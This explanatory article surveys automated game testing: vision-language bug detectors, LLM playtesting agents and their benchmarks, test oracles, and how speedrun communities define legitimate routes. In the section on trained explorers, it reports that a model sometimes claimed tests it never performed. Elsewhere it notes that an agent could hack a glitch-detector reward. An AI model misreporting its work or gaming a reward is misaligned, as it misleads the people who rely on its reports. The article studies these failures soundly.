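In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model on 41 hours of real game-testing video. They sampled 19,738 frames, about one every seven or eight seconds, and asked the model whether each contained a bug. With a single simple prompt, it answered correctly 72 per cent of the time, and half of the frames it flagged had no bug. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the model replaced hours of watching, though a person would still have to check every flagged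 frame.

In another test, VideoGlitchBench, a model has to describe every glitch in a video clip and give its start and end times, rather than answer a yes-or-no question. For *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 5,238 clips that players had posted on Reddit. The clips come from 120 games and last 19 seconds on average. Another language model grades how well each description matches one that people have checked. The F1 score combines precision (the share of reports that are right) and recall (the share of known glitches that the model found).

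The best model working alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 26.0 per cent. Many mistakes occurred because the models lacked information about what is normal in a particular game. In *Human: Fall Flat*, where the characters are deliberately floppy, one model reported their bent limbs as glitches and missed a crane that was coming apart.

Zheng's group therefore built a system called GLIDE, which first summarises the whole clip. It then stages a debate about each suspicious moment. One copy of the model plays a tester who argues that there is a glitch, another plays a game designer who looks for an innocent explanation, and a third decides between them. Finally, the system links sightings of the same glitch at different times. GLIDE raised the best score to 40.5 per cent, achieved by a small model that had scored 21.6 per cent by itself. With another small model, leaving out the debate lowered the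 score from 39.1 to 32.2 per cent.

These scores also come from older models, released in 2024 and 2025. Since every clip contains a glitch, the test can't measure how many false reports a model would make during an hour of ordinary play.

### An agent that plays quests

In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe Buddy, an agent they built at Riot Games mainly to check that players can finish a quest. Checking this is dull work for a person, but quests break easily. For example, a character that the player must talk to may appear behind an impassable wall.

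Buddy was tested in *Dogwood*, a small 3D role-playing game in which the player explores, talks to characters, collects items and fights turn-based battles. The game is unpublished, so a language model can't have learned a walkthrough from the internet.

Buddy mostly reads the game's state directly instead of looking at the screen, though it can take a screenshot when needed. It acts through a set of tools. When the model chooses to talk to a character, for example, a program inside the game finds the character, walks there and opens the conversation. The program then reports what happened and sends an updated description of the surroundings. The model needs this feedback because Buddy may not reach the place it was told to walk to, for example if it gets stuck behind a wall.

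The model can also write short programs that combine several tools. To find a certain kind of enemy, it can list likely places from the map, then run a loop that visits each one until it finds the enemy. This avoids calling the model at every step. A goal stays active until the model marks it complete, and if the model stops before then, the system prompts it to continue.

Told only to win the game, Buddy completed all 18 steps of the main quest and a side quest in 12 of 14 runs. The successful runs took from 22 minutes to more than two and a half hours. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, the median cost was 69 cents. The character couldn't die and won every fight instantly, so these runs left out most of the danger.

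In a separate run with normal combat, GPT-6 Astra finished the main quest in 39 minutes without dying. It fled from some bandits with 5 of its 110 health points left, bought a helmet and poison, hired two allies, and won the rematch. This single run shows that Buddy can cope with combat, but not how reliably.

When something goes wrong, Buddy files a bug ticket. The model records the expected result, the observed result, and whether the problem prevents further play. The system adds the character's position, the state of the quest, the time and the latest screenshot. In one run, the character got stuck between a cart and a rock because the rock's collision shape didn't match the navigation mesh well. After several attempts, the model freed the character and continued the quest.

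After Buddy finishes a quest, a second model turns the record of the run into a script that runs without a model. The script is a hierarchical task network, which divides a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action, such as picking up an item. Every task has a completion condition and may have several methods, with conditions for using them. The second model removes the exploring and wrong turns, then runs the script in the game and fixes failures until the script completes the quest. One early script failed because it went to where a character had stood during the original run, but that character moves around. The finished script for the whole game takes 7.6 minutes to run.

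A studio can run such a script after every update for almost nothing. The script should also be more likely than a tool-assisted speedrun to keep working after small changes, because it checks the state of the game before each action, while a speedrun file replays the same button presses on the same frames. But the script follows a known solution, so a successful run shows only that players can still finish the quest that way. It may miss new bugs elsewhere in the quest.

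### Finding planted bugs in quests

Maniar and Banatt made a test called BugGym to measure how well Buddy finds bugs. It has 48 small scenarios, each with a clean version and a version containing one planted bug. Each model played all 96 versions without access to the source code or a description of the bugs.

Thirty-seven of the planted bugs break the game. For example, two quests may interfere with each other, or the player may be able to destroy an item needed for a quest. The other 11 are design faults, such as directions that lead to the wrong place, a quest log that gives away a twist, or a necessary item that drops 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

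GPT-6.1 Sol judged the bug reports, with access to the source code, the list of planted bugs and the full record of play. If a report didn't match a planted bug, it also checked whether the report described a real, unintended one. Maniar and Banatt count reports of real, unintended bugs towards precision but not recall.

| Model | Planted bugs found | Recall | Reports | Precision | Unplanned bugs found |
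|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 | 64.6% | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 | 64.6% | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 | 54.2% | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 | 43.8% | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |

Precision was much higher than in the tests on recordings. The judge rejected none of Astra's 67 reports and left one undecided. This may be partly because Buddy reads exact facts from the game, so it doesn't have to guess from a blurry frame whether a quest has registered an item, and because it can repeat an action before reporting a bug. The 11 bugs that the researchers had not planted are also useful evidence.

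Even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs, and the published results don't show which types these were. The ranking is also uncertain. With only 48 bugs, the margin of error around the top detection rate of 64.6 per cent is about 14 percentage points, and Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per trial while the other two models had 30.

Using a model as judge adds some uncertainty. Judging is much easier than testing when the judge has the source code and an answer key, but GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own reports and those of two other OpenAI models. Maniar and Banatt don't report how often human testers agreed with it. They also say that their environment was relatively small, that they ran few trials of the different models, and that they wanted to show the approach is feasible.

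For finding exploits, Buddy's tools are a more serious limit. Buddy can walk to a place, talk, trade and choose a combat action, but it can't hold a jump button for three frames or turn in mid-air, so it can't perform tricks like the backward long jumps in *Super Mario 64*. It would probably also miss the hole in EA's Exploit level, because its walking depends on the navigation mesh and it would go round the wall, like the scripted bot. The software that runs Buddy could let it use a keyboard and mouse, but Maniar and Banatt switched this off. They say other systems, with specially trained controls, are better suited to games where timing matters.

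Agents of this kind have also worked in games much bigger than *Dogwood*. TITAN, which Wang and colleagues presented in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), looks for bugs in commercial online role-playing games. According to Maniar and Banatt, who modelled BugGym on TITAN's evaluation, TITAN combines structured game state with guidance on which actions to take, a memory, and a step in which the model reflects on its progress. TITAN is a custom system, while Buddy runs on general software for coding agents, and TITAN has no equivalent of Buddy's conversion into scripts. A live online game also has no complete list of bugs against which to measure recall.

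### Looking for faults in 3D worlds

Buddy gets much of its information from the game's internal state, which may not show that a lamp has changed colour or a chair is hanging in the air. *WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that see the world from a first-person view. It has 213 tasks, each with one hidden fault, in 13 environments ranging from a family house to a medieval village.

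The agent starts with a description of the scene, a hint about the type of fault and an example. It may then take up to 40 actions, such as moving, turning, waiting or opening a door, and can look back at earlier views. It must support its report with images. GPT-6 Astra judges the reports.

About ten doctoral students in computer science attempted the same tasks, with up to ten minutes for each, and succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time. The best agent in the study, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 42.3 per cent of the time and cost about three dollars per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed with 32.4 per cent and Claude Opus 5 with 28.2 per cent.

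Astra did best on objects that make no sense where they are, finding 68 per cent of them, and on visible faults such as floating objects, finding 59 per cent. Both kinds can often be seen in a single view. Faults that appear on contact, such as walls that don't stop the player, are the most interesting for exploits, but Astra found only 29 per cent of them. It found 12.5 per cent of changes over time, while people found 78 per cent. To notice that a sign has vanished, an agent has to look at it, turn away, come back and compare the two views.

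On the 126 tasks made in Unreal Engine, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 31.0 per cent of the time with the hint and 15.9 per cent without it, with no example in either case. A studio usually doesn't know what type of bug to expect, so the main results are likely to overstate how well these agents would do in practice. When researchers hid three bugs in one world, told Gemini how many there were and kept the limit of 40 actions, it found all three in only two of 42 runs.

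Jiang and colleagues also asked people to watch videos of Astra's exploration and decide whether it had exposed the fault, meaning that it had reached and triggered it. Astra exposed the fault in 68.1 per cent of tasks and identified 62.1 per cent of the faults it exposed. Multiplying the two gives its success rate of 42.3 per cent. Failures to expose a fault were therefore about as common as failures to recognise an exposed one, and perfecting either skill alone would still have left Astra well below the human score.

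In a cheaper design, a small model trained to play games explores for 60 seconds without explaining its choices, and a VLM then analyses the recording. The best success rate was 17.4 per cent. The small model exposed only 34.7 per cent of the faults, and the VLM could not return to the game to look again.

### Six explorers and a reviewer

Yang and colleagues, whose formula separates reaching, triggering and recognising bugs, also used an explorer that needs little compute, but trained it to look for bugs. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Its teacher was Gemini 4 Argon, which explored practice worlds with planted faults. None of these worlds appears in WorldAuditBench.

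The teacher followed a rule from the theory of searching for lost objects. At each point, check the place with the highest value of

p × q / c

where p is the probability that the fault is there, q is the probability that the check would reveal it, and c is the cost of checking, here the walking distance. Suppose a fence 4 metres away has a 10 per cent chance of lacking collision, and walking into it would reveal this 90 per cent of the time. Its value is 0.1 × 0.9 / 4 = 0.0225. A cupboard 20 metres away has a 30 per cent chance of a fault that a look would reveal half the time, so its value is 0.0075. The agent should walk into the fence first. If the fence stops it, the chance that the fence is faulty drops to about 1 per cent, and the agent moves on. Argon got this rule in words and estimated the values from what it saw.

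The small model was never given the rule. It learned from 2,599 of Argon's recordings in which the report matched the planted fault and the game engine confirmed the evidence. In the part of the training worlds built for web browsers, only 31 per cent of Argon's attempts passed this check, and for missing collision only 11 per cent did. The engine's logs also showed that Argon sometimes reported tests that had never happened, claiming to have walked through an object when it had only walked past it. A studio that relies on such agents should keep these logs, because a fluent report doesn't prove that the test took place.

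In the finished system, six copies of the small model explore a world separately, each with 40 actions. Argon then reviews the recordings one at a time and proposes up to three possible faults from each. Finally, it compares all the proposals and discards those the images don't support. In the medieval village, none of the copies noticed that a windmill's sails lay flat on the roof like a helicopter's rotor. Argon spotted the fault in one recording, confirmed it with views from two others, and discarded ten wrong proposals.

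Yang and colleagues measured where each tester succeeded and failed:

| Tester | Faults reached | Faults triggered | Triggered faults recognised | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, untrained | 40.0% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 3.8% | $0.02 |
| Small model, trained | 72.3% | 65.7% | 19.0% | 15.7% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 4 Argon alone | 88.7% | 85.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% | $3.22 |
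| Six trained explorers, Argon reviewing | 91.1% | 88.3% | 58.0% | 55.9% | $0.69 |

The first two columns of rates are shares of all tasks. The researchers used distances and viewing angles to decide what counted as reaching or triggering a fault, so multiplying the rates doesn't give the exact share of tasks solved.

Training roughly doubled the share of faults that the small model triggered, but the model still recognised fewer than one in five of the faults it triggered. Six copies together triggered slightly more faults than Argon alone, but pooling the copies' own reports gave a success rate of only 38.0 per cent. Argon's review raised the rate to 55.9 per cent by finding many faults that the copies had recorded without noticing.

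The lead over Argon alone is two tasks out of 213, which could easily be chance, but Argon alone costs 4.6 times as much and takes about twice as long. Argon is expensive as an explorer because it rereads its growing record of the session before every decision, whereas as a reviewer it reads each recording once.

Better exploration would not help either design much. Argon alone triggers 85 per cent of the faults but fails to recognise more than a third of them. Changes over time are again the worst category. The six explorers reached 87.5 per cent of them, but the system found only 22.5 per cent. Having Argon review its own recordings also didn't help. For faults that appear on contact, the system found 46.3 per cent and Argon alone found 43.9 per cent, both well ahead of Astra but far behind people, who found 81.3 per cent.

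### Compared with reinforcement learning

The agents in this section can start on a new game without training, though somebody at the studio has to write Buddy's tools and the program that carries them out. EA's RL agents needed similar tools, plus a reward and hours of training for each level, and they had to be trained again when the level changed.

These models can also find faults that no simple reward would reveal. An RL agent learns the way by trial and error, so it can complete a quest without using the directions, even if they are wrong. A language model that follows the directions to the wrong place can report the contradiction. Its report describes the expected and actual results, while the agent in EA's Exploit level left only a heat map.

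These testers are slow. Exploring alone in the Unreal Engine worlds, Argon took an average of 13.6 minutes for at most 40 actions, or at least 20 seconds per action. EA's agents made about 200,000 interactions in that time. Argon's actions also cost at least 8 cents each, so a million would cost at least $80,000. Buddy with GPT-5.6 Luna is much cheaper, at roughly a quarter of a cent per tool call, and one call can cover a long walk. But it is still impractical for tests that need hundreds of thousands of attempts, such as shooting at the goalie in *NHL 26*.

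A model that can infer what a wall is for needs far fewer attempts, so the number of actions it can try is a poor measure of how well it finds bugs that one sensible test would reveal. That number matters when success depends on exact positions and timing that nobody can work out in advance. RL or a search program remains the better choice for those exploits, because it can control the buttons every few frames and keep trying even if most attempts fail.

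A studio could combine RL agents and VLMs by having a VLM review recordings of the agents' play. The cheap explorer's poor results in WorldAuditBench suggest some caution, because a reviewer can find only the bugs that the explorer has triggered. Given a day, EA's curiosity-driven agents would reach much more of a map, but they have no incentive to look away from a lamp and back to check whether it has changed colour.

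## Deciding automatically whether something is a bug

An agent can put a game into a faulty state and report nothing, as EA's agent did when it walked through the missing wall. To report a fault, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell what should have happened instead. The difficulty of building one is known as the test oracle problem. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) counts it among the most significant challenges in software testing, because developers rarely have a complete description of how their program should behave. Testers therefore use partial oracles, which check only some of a program's behaviour.

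One fault from EA's 500-metre map shows how much these oracles differ. Agents climbed a corner of a wall to a platform that players were supposed to reach only by elevator. Even with a full recording of the climb, including every input, position and image, most of the oracles that studios can run cheaply would not flag it as a bug.

### Crashes, slow frames and stuck characters

Crashes are the easiest faults to recognise, because a crash is a fault in any game. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022) mentions ICARUS, a testing framework for adventure games that reports crashes and also "blockers", where the game stays stuck for a certain time. Someone has to choose that time, and if it is too short, a long cutscene might count as a blocker. The bigger limit is that most faults leave the game running. *AI for Games in the Foundation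 Model Era* cites a study of bug reports at the Chinese company NetEase, which found that graphical glitches were frequent and that testing for crashes alone missed them.

A drop in frame rate is almost as easy to measure. Tufano and colleagues built RELINE, which trains an RL agent to play a game and find places where it slows down. The agent's reward is the sum of one for playing well and one for finding low frame rates. In the open-source 3D game *SuperTuxKart*, RELINE gives developers videos of areas with unusually low frame rates. How large a drop matters depends on the game. Losing 1 per cent of the frames may be harmless in a role-playing game but could make a player lose a fight in an action game. An oracle that looks for unusually slow areas could also pass a game that is slow everywhere.

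The researchers first tried RELINE on simpler games, including one in which the player moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. They marked two stretches of the track as slow and gave the agent 50 points for entering each one, compared with 1 point for every step it kept the pole up. Agents trained with this bonus found at least one of the stretches in a median of 984 out of 1,000 games, compared with 706 for agents trained only to balance the pole. The researchers didn't make the game slow down in those stretches, because they wanted to keep training fast. The experiment therefore shows that such a reward can steer an agent towards slow places, but it doesn't test how well the oracle detects them. The elevator climb wouldn't trigger this oracle unless the view from the wall was slow to draw.

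EA's counts of where agents stood when their time ran out can serve as an oracle for stuck characters. *World of Bugs* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2022) includes a suitable test, an elevator shaft where an agent can get stuck at the bottom after a particular sequence of actions. The count stands out if hundreds of agents end up there, but if only one in 10,000 does, the spot looks like any other place where an agent happened to run out of time. A character that has climbed to the platform can keep walking, so this oracle doesn't flag that case either.

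### Rules written by designers

Developers can also write down conditions that should always hold, called invariants. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2022) gives the example of checking a character's height at every step to detect when it falls through the floor. This check is harder to write if the playable area has an irregular shape or changes during play. Invariants can also contain mistakes, and they cover only what a developer thought of.

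A forbidden zone, like those EA drew on its map, misses the elevator climb because players are allowed on the platform. A more specific rule would catch it by requiring that anyone on the platform has ridden the elevator since last touching the ground. This rule depends on the character's history as well as its position. It would also raise an alarm if an explosion threw a player onto the platform, and a designer would have to decide whether that was acceptable. In practice, though, a designer worried enough to write this rule would probably have checked the wall already.

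With a scenario graph, the map of intended steps that Ariyurek and colleagues used for their puzzle games, testers don't have to think of each shortcut in advance. If the graph's only arrow to the platform comes from the elevator, a character that arrives from the ground triggers an alarm, even though nobody considered the wall as a route.

The graph works best when a game has few legitimate routes, because each one the designer leaves out will cause a false alarm, and the climb may be hard to spot among the false alarms. If players can complete ten quests in any order, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished quests, and twenty quests give more than a million. *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (2026) adds that in open-world games the same actions can lead to different behaviour from one run to the next, and that developers find it hard to define the expected outcome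 precisely.

### Comparing builds and comparing plays

A studio can compare the new version of a game with an older one that it trusts, which avoids having to describe correct behaviour. *SAGE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, diff-Qlearning, which plays each episode in both versions and rewards the agent for finding differences. If an update made the corner climbable, the same inputs would take the character to a different place in each version. The method would miss the bug if the corner was already climbable in the older version. It also reports differences that the developers intended, so someone has to separate those from the bugs.

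SAGE itself is a system for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that an update hasn't broken anything. It works without the game's source code:

1. A language model proposes 20 ways to complete each task, and an RL agent learns to imitate them.
2. The agent explores further, with a reward for completing the task plus 1/n for a state it has visited n times.
3. The program joins the agent's moves into a graph and extracts routes to the goal, each of which becomes a test.
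4. It discards a test if another is at least as good on every measure of cost, coverage and rarity, and better on one.
5. When an update arrives, the language model reads the update notes, and the program favours tests that involve the changed features or a wide variety of interactions.

Cai and colleagues tried this on two updates each of a version of *Overcooked* and a modified *Minecraft*. They compared it with recordings by three experienced testers, who needed about six hours each per update. The table shows the average number of distinct bugs that each method triggered, with SAGE running half of its tests:

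| Tester | *Overcooked*, first update | *Overcooked*, second | *Minecraft*, first | *Minecraft*, second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human recordings | 40.3 | 65.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| SAGE | 37.5 | 57.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| diff-Qlearning | 28.4 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Random play | 23.9 | 35.4 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary RL agent | 19.3 | 26.4 | 23.3 | 25.7 |

SAGE came close to the human testers, but these figures are weak evidence of how well it recognises bugs. The researchers already knew the bugs and had built a trigger for each one, so the program could count a bug whenever its trigger fired. A studio looking for unknown bugs has no such triggers and would have to rely on SAGE's much weaker oracle, which treats a test as valid if it can still reach its goal. If it can't, a person has to review the test or the system has to generate a new one.

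That oracle would accept the elevator climb, since the character reaches the platform. It might even flag the repair as a possible bug. If SAGE had saved the climb as a test and the designers then repaired the wall, the test would fail and go to a person for review.

The experiment also shows why an oracle should recognise when the same bug recurs. In the first *Overcooked* update, the ordinary RL agent triggered bugs about 25,800 times but found only 19 different ones, while the human recordings contained about 740 bug occurrences, covering 40 different bugs.

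Metamorphic testing compares two related plays of the same version of a game. The tester doesn't need to know the correct result of either play, only how the two results should be related. Takemura and Tsuchiya, in *Applying metamorphic testing to a 2D physics engine*, built a framework to run such checks automatically on a physics engine, the software that makes objects fall and collide in a game. A simple check would be to move a whole scene ten metres to the right and confirm that a ball thrown in it lands ten metres further right, give or take a rounding error. This could expose a collision fault that depends on an object's position, but it would miss any fault that affects both plays equally, such as a building corner that players can still climb after the building is moved.

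Another relation that would detect the climb is that agents shouldn't be able to reach the platform without the elevator. A studio could remove the elevator and send the same exploring agents onto the map again. If they still reached the platform, there would have to be another way up. The studio would need only a list of the things meant to control access, such as elevators, keys and locked doors, and wouldn't have to suspect a particular wall. If the agents didn't reach the platform, there might still be another way up that they failed to find.

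### Learning what looks wrong

Some bugs are visible only in the rendered image, and developers can't easily describe them with rules. In *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslén and Tollmar report that a search of EA's bug tracker found more than 20,000 tickets on graphical issues for one game. They judged detectors that look for anything unusual to be impractical, and chose instead to train a classifier on examples of known glitches.

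*Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Rendered Glitches in Video Games* (García Ling, Tollmar and Gisslén, 2024) describes a neural network classifier from 2020. The researchers took 12,700 pictures of 127 objects and damaged the surface images, or textures, in four-fifths of them. They stretched or blurred some textures, and removed others or replaced them with a placeholder. They then tested the network on objects that weren't in its training data.

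The classifier detected about 88 per cent of the glitches. The paper gives the false alarm rate on normal images as 8.7 per cent in the summary, 6.7 per cent in the results and 6.3 per cent in the conclusion. Even the lowest rate is a problem because the network can check 60 images a second. At that speed, an hour of glitch-free play would produce between 13,600 and 18,800 false alarms, although many would come from nearly identical images. Averaging the results for 20 views of the same object raised the accuracy only from 83.2 to 86.4 per cent.

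When the placeholder was plain white, the network learned to treat white objects as glitches. A checked pattern with letters on it reduced these mistakes. García Ling and colleagues suggest rewarding a test agent for the graphical glitches that such a network finds. If the network had been trained with the white placeholder, the agent might hack its reward by looking at white walls instead of finding real glitches.

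The classifier tends to miss types of glitch it wasn't trained on, and it can also be less accurate on new games. *Automating Artifact Detection in Video Games* (Davarmanesh, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar detector was 84 per cent accurate on games it was trained on and 69 per cent accurate on new ones.

Wilkins and Stathis took the approach that EA had rejected and trained their network only on normal images, 300,000 of them. The network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, then reconstructs the image from that list. It should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests a glitch. They ranked images by this error and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every faulty image ranks above every normal one. The network scored 0.990 for a black screen, 0.973 for missing textures and 0.939 for holes in the boundary of the level, but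 only 0.156 for walking through objects.

That last score matters most for exploits. The game doesn't draw the inside of an object, so once the player is inside, the object vanishes and the view looks normal. Wilkins and Stathis point out that a developer only needs to see the moment when the player passes through the surface, which the network may detect more easily. However, a studio with an unfinished game is unlikely to have bug-free images for training.

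Neither detector would be likely to flag the elevator climb, because the wall has the right texture and the character doesn't pass through anything. If the training images came from agents that had already found the corner, the network would even have learned the climb as normal.

### Why exploits are harder than crashes

Most oracles miss the climb because the game's code works as programmed. If the rules let characters climb any slope of less than 50 degrees and the corner slopes at 48, the movement code correctly lets the character up. The climb is a bug only because the designers wanted players to use the elevator.

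A crash is a bug in any game, but whether climbing a 48-degree slope is a bug depends on where it happens, since the same climb may be the intended route up a hill a few metres away. Wilkins and Stathis describe both the game's code and the oracle (the rules for checking the game) as attempts to write down the developers' intention. An exploit becomes possible where the code fails to capture that intention, and the oracle misses the exploit if its rules leave out the same thing.

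People who know what the designers intended can recognise the climb as a bug immediately, and playtesters had to make this kind of judgement about the scoring strategies in *NHL 26*. But human review is the most labour-intensive oracle. EA's 320 exploring agents would produce 7,680 hours of play in a day even if the game ran at normal speed, so people can review only a small selection. A reviewer who doesn't know that the elevator is compulsory may also mistake the climb for a clever route. Speedrunners face a similar question when they decide which glitches to allow in a record.

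### Can a model infer the intention?

Studios already write down many of their intentions in design documents, quest descriptions and update notes. A language model can compare these with what an agent did, which might provide some of the benefits of human review at a much lower cost.

Recent work gives some support to this idea. Buddy achieved high precision without a description of the planted bugs. TITAN, the system for online role-playing games, also uses a language model as its oracle. *Enhancing Automated Video Game Regression Testing through Behavior-Driven Development and Imitation Learning* (Mastain and Petrillo, 2026) proposes defining a game's expected behaviour in ordinary language and using those descriptions to guide RL agents. PlaytestArena, another 2026 system covered in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, has an agent play browser games and judge what it sees against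 a list of criteria for each task. Somebody has already turned the intended behaviour into those criteria, which is much of the work.

Extra context should also help a model avoid false alarms, such as reporting a character that is supposed to be floppy. *RefGlitch-Bench* (2026) gives a model a second image from the same video to show how the game normally looks, because a single screenshot often doesn't have enough information. But when a climb looks normal, a reference image can't show whether the designers intended it.

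The task still seems difficult, since even Buddy's best models missed about a third of the planted bugs. *GBQA*, a benchmark of 30 games with 124 human-verified bugs, describes finding bugs as considerably harder for language models than writing code. Neither result is specific to exploits, which are presumably among the harder cases.

The documents may be a worse obstacle than the model's ability. The sentence "players reach the platform by elevator" in a design document could be a requirement or just a description of the usual route. "Players must restore the power before they can reach the platform" is much clearer, because a player who climbs to the platform instead skips something the designers wanted them to do. Documents also go out of date. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the update notes of some commercial games are fragmented or even misleading, and they wrote the notes for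 their experiment themselves.

Source code is a poor substitute for a design document when deciding whether something is a bug. Mu and colleagues showed that a language model can use source code to decide what to test, but if a model inferred the climbing rules from the movement code, it would label the corner as meant to be climbable.

The most promising approach is probably to let agents that are cheap to run explore the game, and have a program extract the distinct routes they found. A language model can then compare each route with the design documents and flag any required steps the agent skipped. This takes one judgement per route instead of one per image, so a designer could check every flagged route. If the designer decides that a flagged route makes the game better, the studio can add it to the documents so that the model doesn't report it again after the next update.

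## Speedrun category rules as definitions of legitimate play

Speedrunners often have to decide whether an unintended route through a game is acceptable, and they publish their decisions as rules. Every record belongs to a category, which sets the goal of a run and the techniques allowed. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) describes the most common ones. In any%, players may reach the ending by almost any means. In 100%, they must also collect or complete everything on an agreed list, and in glitchless they can't use glitches. Players can combine these, as in glitchless 100%. Many games also have categories that ban a few glitches by name and allow the rest. Speed Demos Archive's *What is a speedrun?* explains that restricted categories exist because a game's any% can be uninteresting.

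### Moderators, proof and the clock

Most of these rules are on speedrun.com, where volunteers moderate the leaderboard for each game. Under the site's *Moderation Rules*, moderators are supposed to treat the board as the community's property and follow the consensus of the game's players. A vote of 51 to 49 may not count as a consensus, because the policy is meant to keep a board from changing whenever opinion shifts slightly.

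Moderators are expected to watch the whole video of a first-place run, but they may check only parts of slower runs. They can reject a run without proving it is fake if the community isn't convinced it is real. *All Proof of Work But No Proof of Play* (Tirmazi, 2025) calls provable verification an open problem and describes failed attempts to solve it with cryptography. A judge can replay the input file of a tool-assisted run, but even a perfect replay wouldn't show that a person had pressed the buttons in real time.

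Every category has to define when timing starts and ends. Runners start and stop their own timers by hand, so moderators take the time from the video. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 Nintendo 64 game, timing starts on the first frame in which the hero, Link, moves in his house. It stops on the first frame of any cutscene that normally follows the final blow to the last boss, Ganon. The player doesn't have to strike that blow, but the game must be able to go on to its "The End" screen, which excludes runs that trigger such a cutscene and then leave the game stuck.

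These timing rules came with a change announced in *Intro skip now allowed*. After several weeks of discussion and a vote, players were allowed to start from a prepared save file instead of watching the opening. The moderators immediately had to add an exception forbidding players from taking a rupee (the game's currency) from a pot in Link's house when they first load such a file.

### Ocarina of Time's rules since 2012

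In 2012, players found a "wrong warp" that took Link from a door in the first dungeon straight to Ganon's castle. *Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) reports that wrong warping cut the any% record from 46 minutes to 21. Players still allowed it in any%, and those who preferred the longer route could use a category called No IM/WW, which banned wrong warps and item manipulation, a group of glitches that put items where they don't belong.

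By about 2019, players disagreed about what else No IM/WW should ban. Its rules also forbade skipping the cutscenes that play when Link leaves a dungeon through a blue warp, but the wording was ambiguous. In the forum thread *Difference between No IM/WW and No IM/WW (new)*, one player recalls that 47 per cent voted to allow these skips and 53 per cent against. Because the vote was close, the moderators split the category. One version would ban only wrong warps and item manipulation, whatever else players discovered. The other would probably ban any new glitch that changed the route its players wanted to keep.

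The second version became Ganondorf Source Requirement, or GSR. Its amended rules ban wrong warps, item manipulation and the disputed cutscene skips. They also require players to get every item from one of its natural sources and to complete a list of tasks, such as getting the light arrows and learning a certain song, before beating Ganon.

Players soon had to vote again because of two more powerful glitches. Stale reference manipulation (SRM) lets players overwrite parts of the game's memory, and arbitrary code execution makes the game run instructions that the player supplies. Kotaku Australia reports that the any% record fell from just under 17 minutes to 7 minutes 48 seconds in about a year. According to Zelda Dungeon's *Zelda Runners*, players voted in late February 2020 to ban arbitrary code execution from every main category except any%. They allowed SRM everywhere except in GSR,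 glitchless and a category called MST.

That settlement didn't last everywhere. A later tool-assisted run on TASVideos describes 100% as a category without SRM and refers to a spreadsheet for the full list of what a player must collect. By 2024, the game's busiest category was "Defeat Ganon No SRM", with 1,135 runners.

In January 2024, one of them, Daniel Baamonde, found a way to drop through the floor of another dungeon into Ganon's castle. *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* (Scott, 2024) explains that this trick also corrupts the game's memory, but by loading too many solid objects at once. The category banned SRM by name but not memory corruption in general, so the new trick was legal. The record fell from 12 minutes 57 seconds to 10 minutes 53 seconds by late February.

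Speedrunners of *The Wind Waker*, a later Zelda game, have since faced the same problem. GamesRadar+ reports that a newly discovered way to execute arbitrary code halved the length of their runs, and they essentially had to write a new rulebook.

A discovery can also make an old ban pointless. Players of *Link's Awakening* on the Switch had banned prepared save files because a file could reveal information from late in the game. Then somebody found a tedious way to get the same information during a run by manipulating the game's random numbers. Zelda Dungeon's February 2020 article reports that players were voting on whether to allow the files so that nobody would have to use the tedious method.

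### What glitchless allows

Link walks faster backwards than forwards. For *Majora's Mask*, which runs on the same engine as *Ocarina of Time*, Zelda Dungeon lists his speed as 8.25 backwards and 5.5 forwards, a difference of 50 per cent. The designers presumably didn't want players to cross the game's fields backwards, but it would be odd for speedrun rules to ban a way of walking.

Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, lists other awkward cases in which the game's mechanics work as programmed. While Link is in mid-air, players let a bomb explode behind him to lengthen his jump, a trick they call a damage boost. They also kill him on purpose because he comes back to life nearer their next goal. Ricksand calls such tricks exploits, a narrower use of the word than is common in game testing, and reserves "glitch" for cases where the mechanic itself is unintended.

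Players voted on the leaderboard's list of permitted and banned techniques. In *Submission #8036*, SwordlessLink quotes the principle behind the list: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." Players may skip any part of the game, however important, if they do it without performing a glitch. Under this rule, the agents' climb to EA's elevator platform would be legal, since they only went up a slope.

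Some *Ocarina of Time* players wanted to judge techniques partly by their results. Glitchless grew out of a Japanese category called Bug Limit. A runner named Makai told Kotaku Australia that the Japanese community considers both the technique and the result when defining a glitch. Baamonde said that most people don't regard the damage boost as a glitch, but that some dislike its effect on the category.

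The community ended up with two glitchless categories. The rules of the second, quoted on TASVideos, are meant to produce a run that "feels like" a glitchless one. They permit fewer techniques. Link is a child in one part of the game and an adult in another, and the rules also require players to complete a list of story quests at the intended age.

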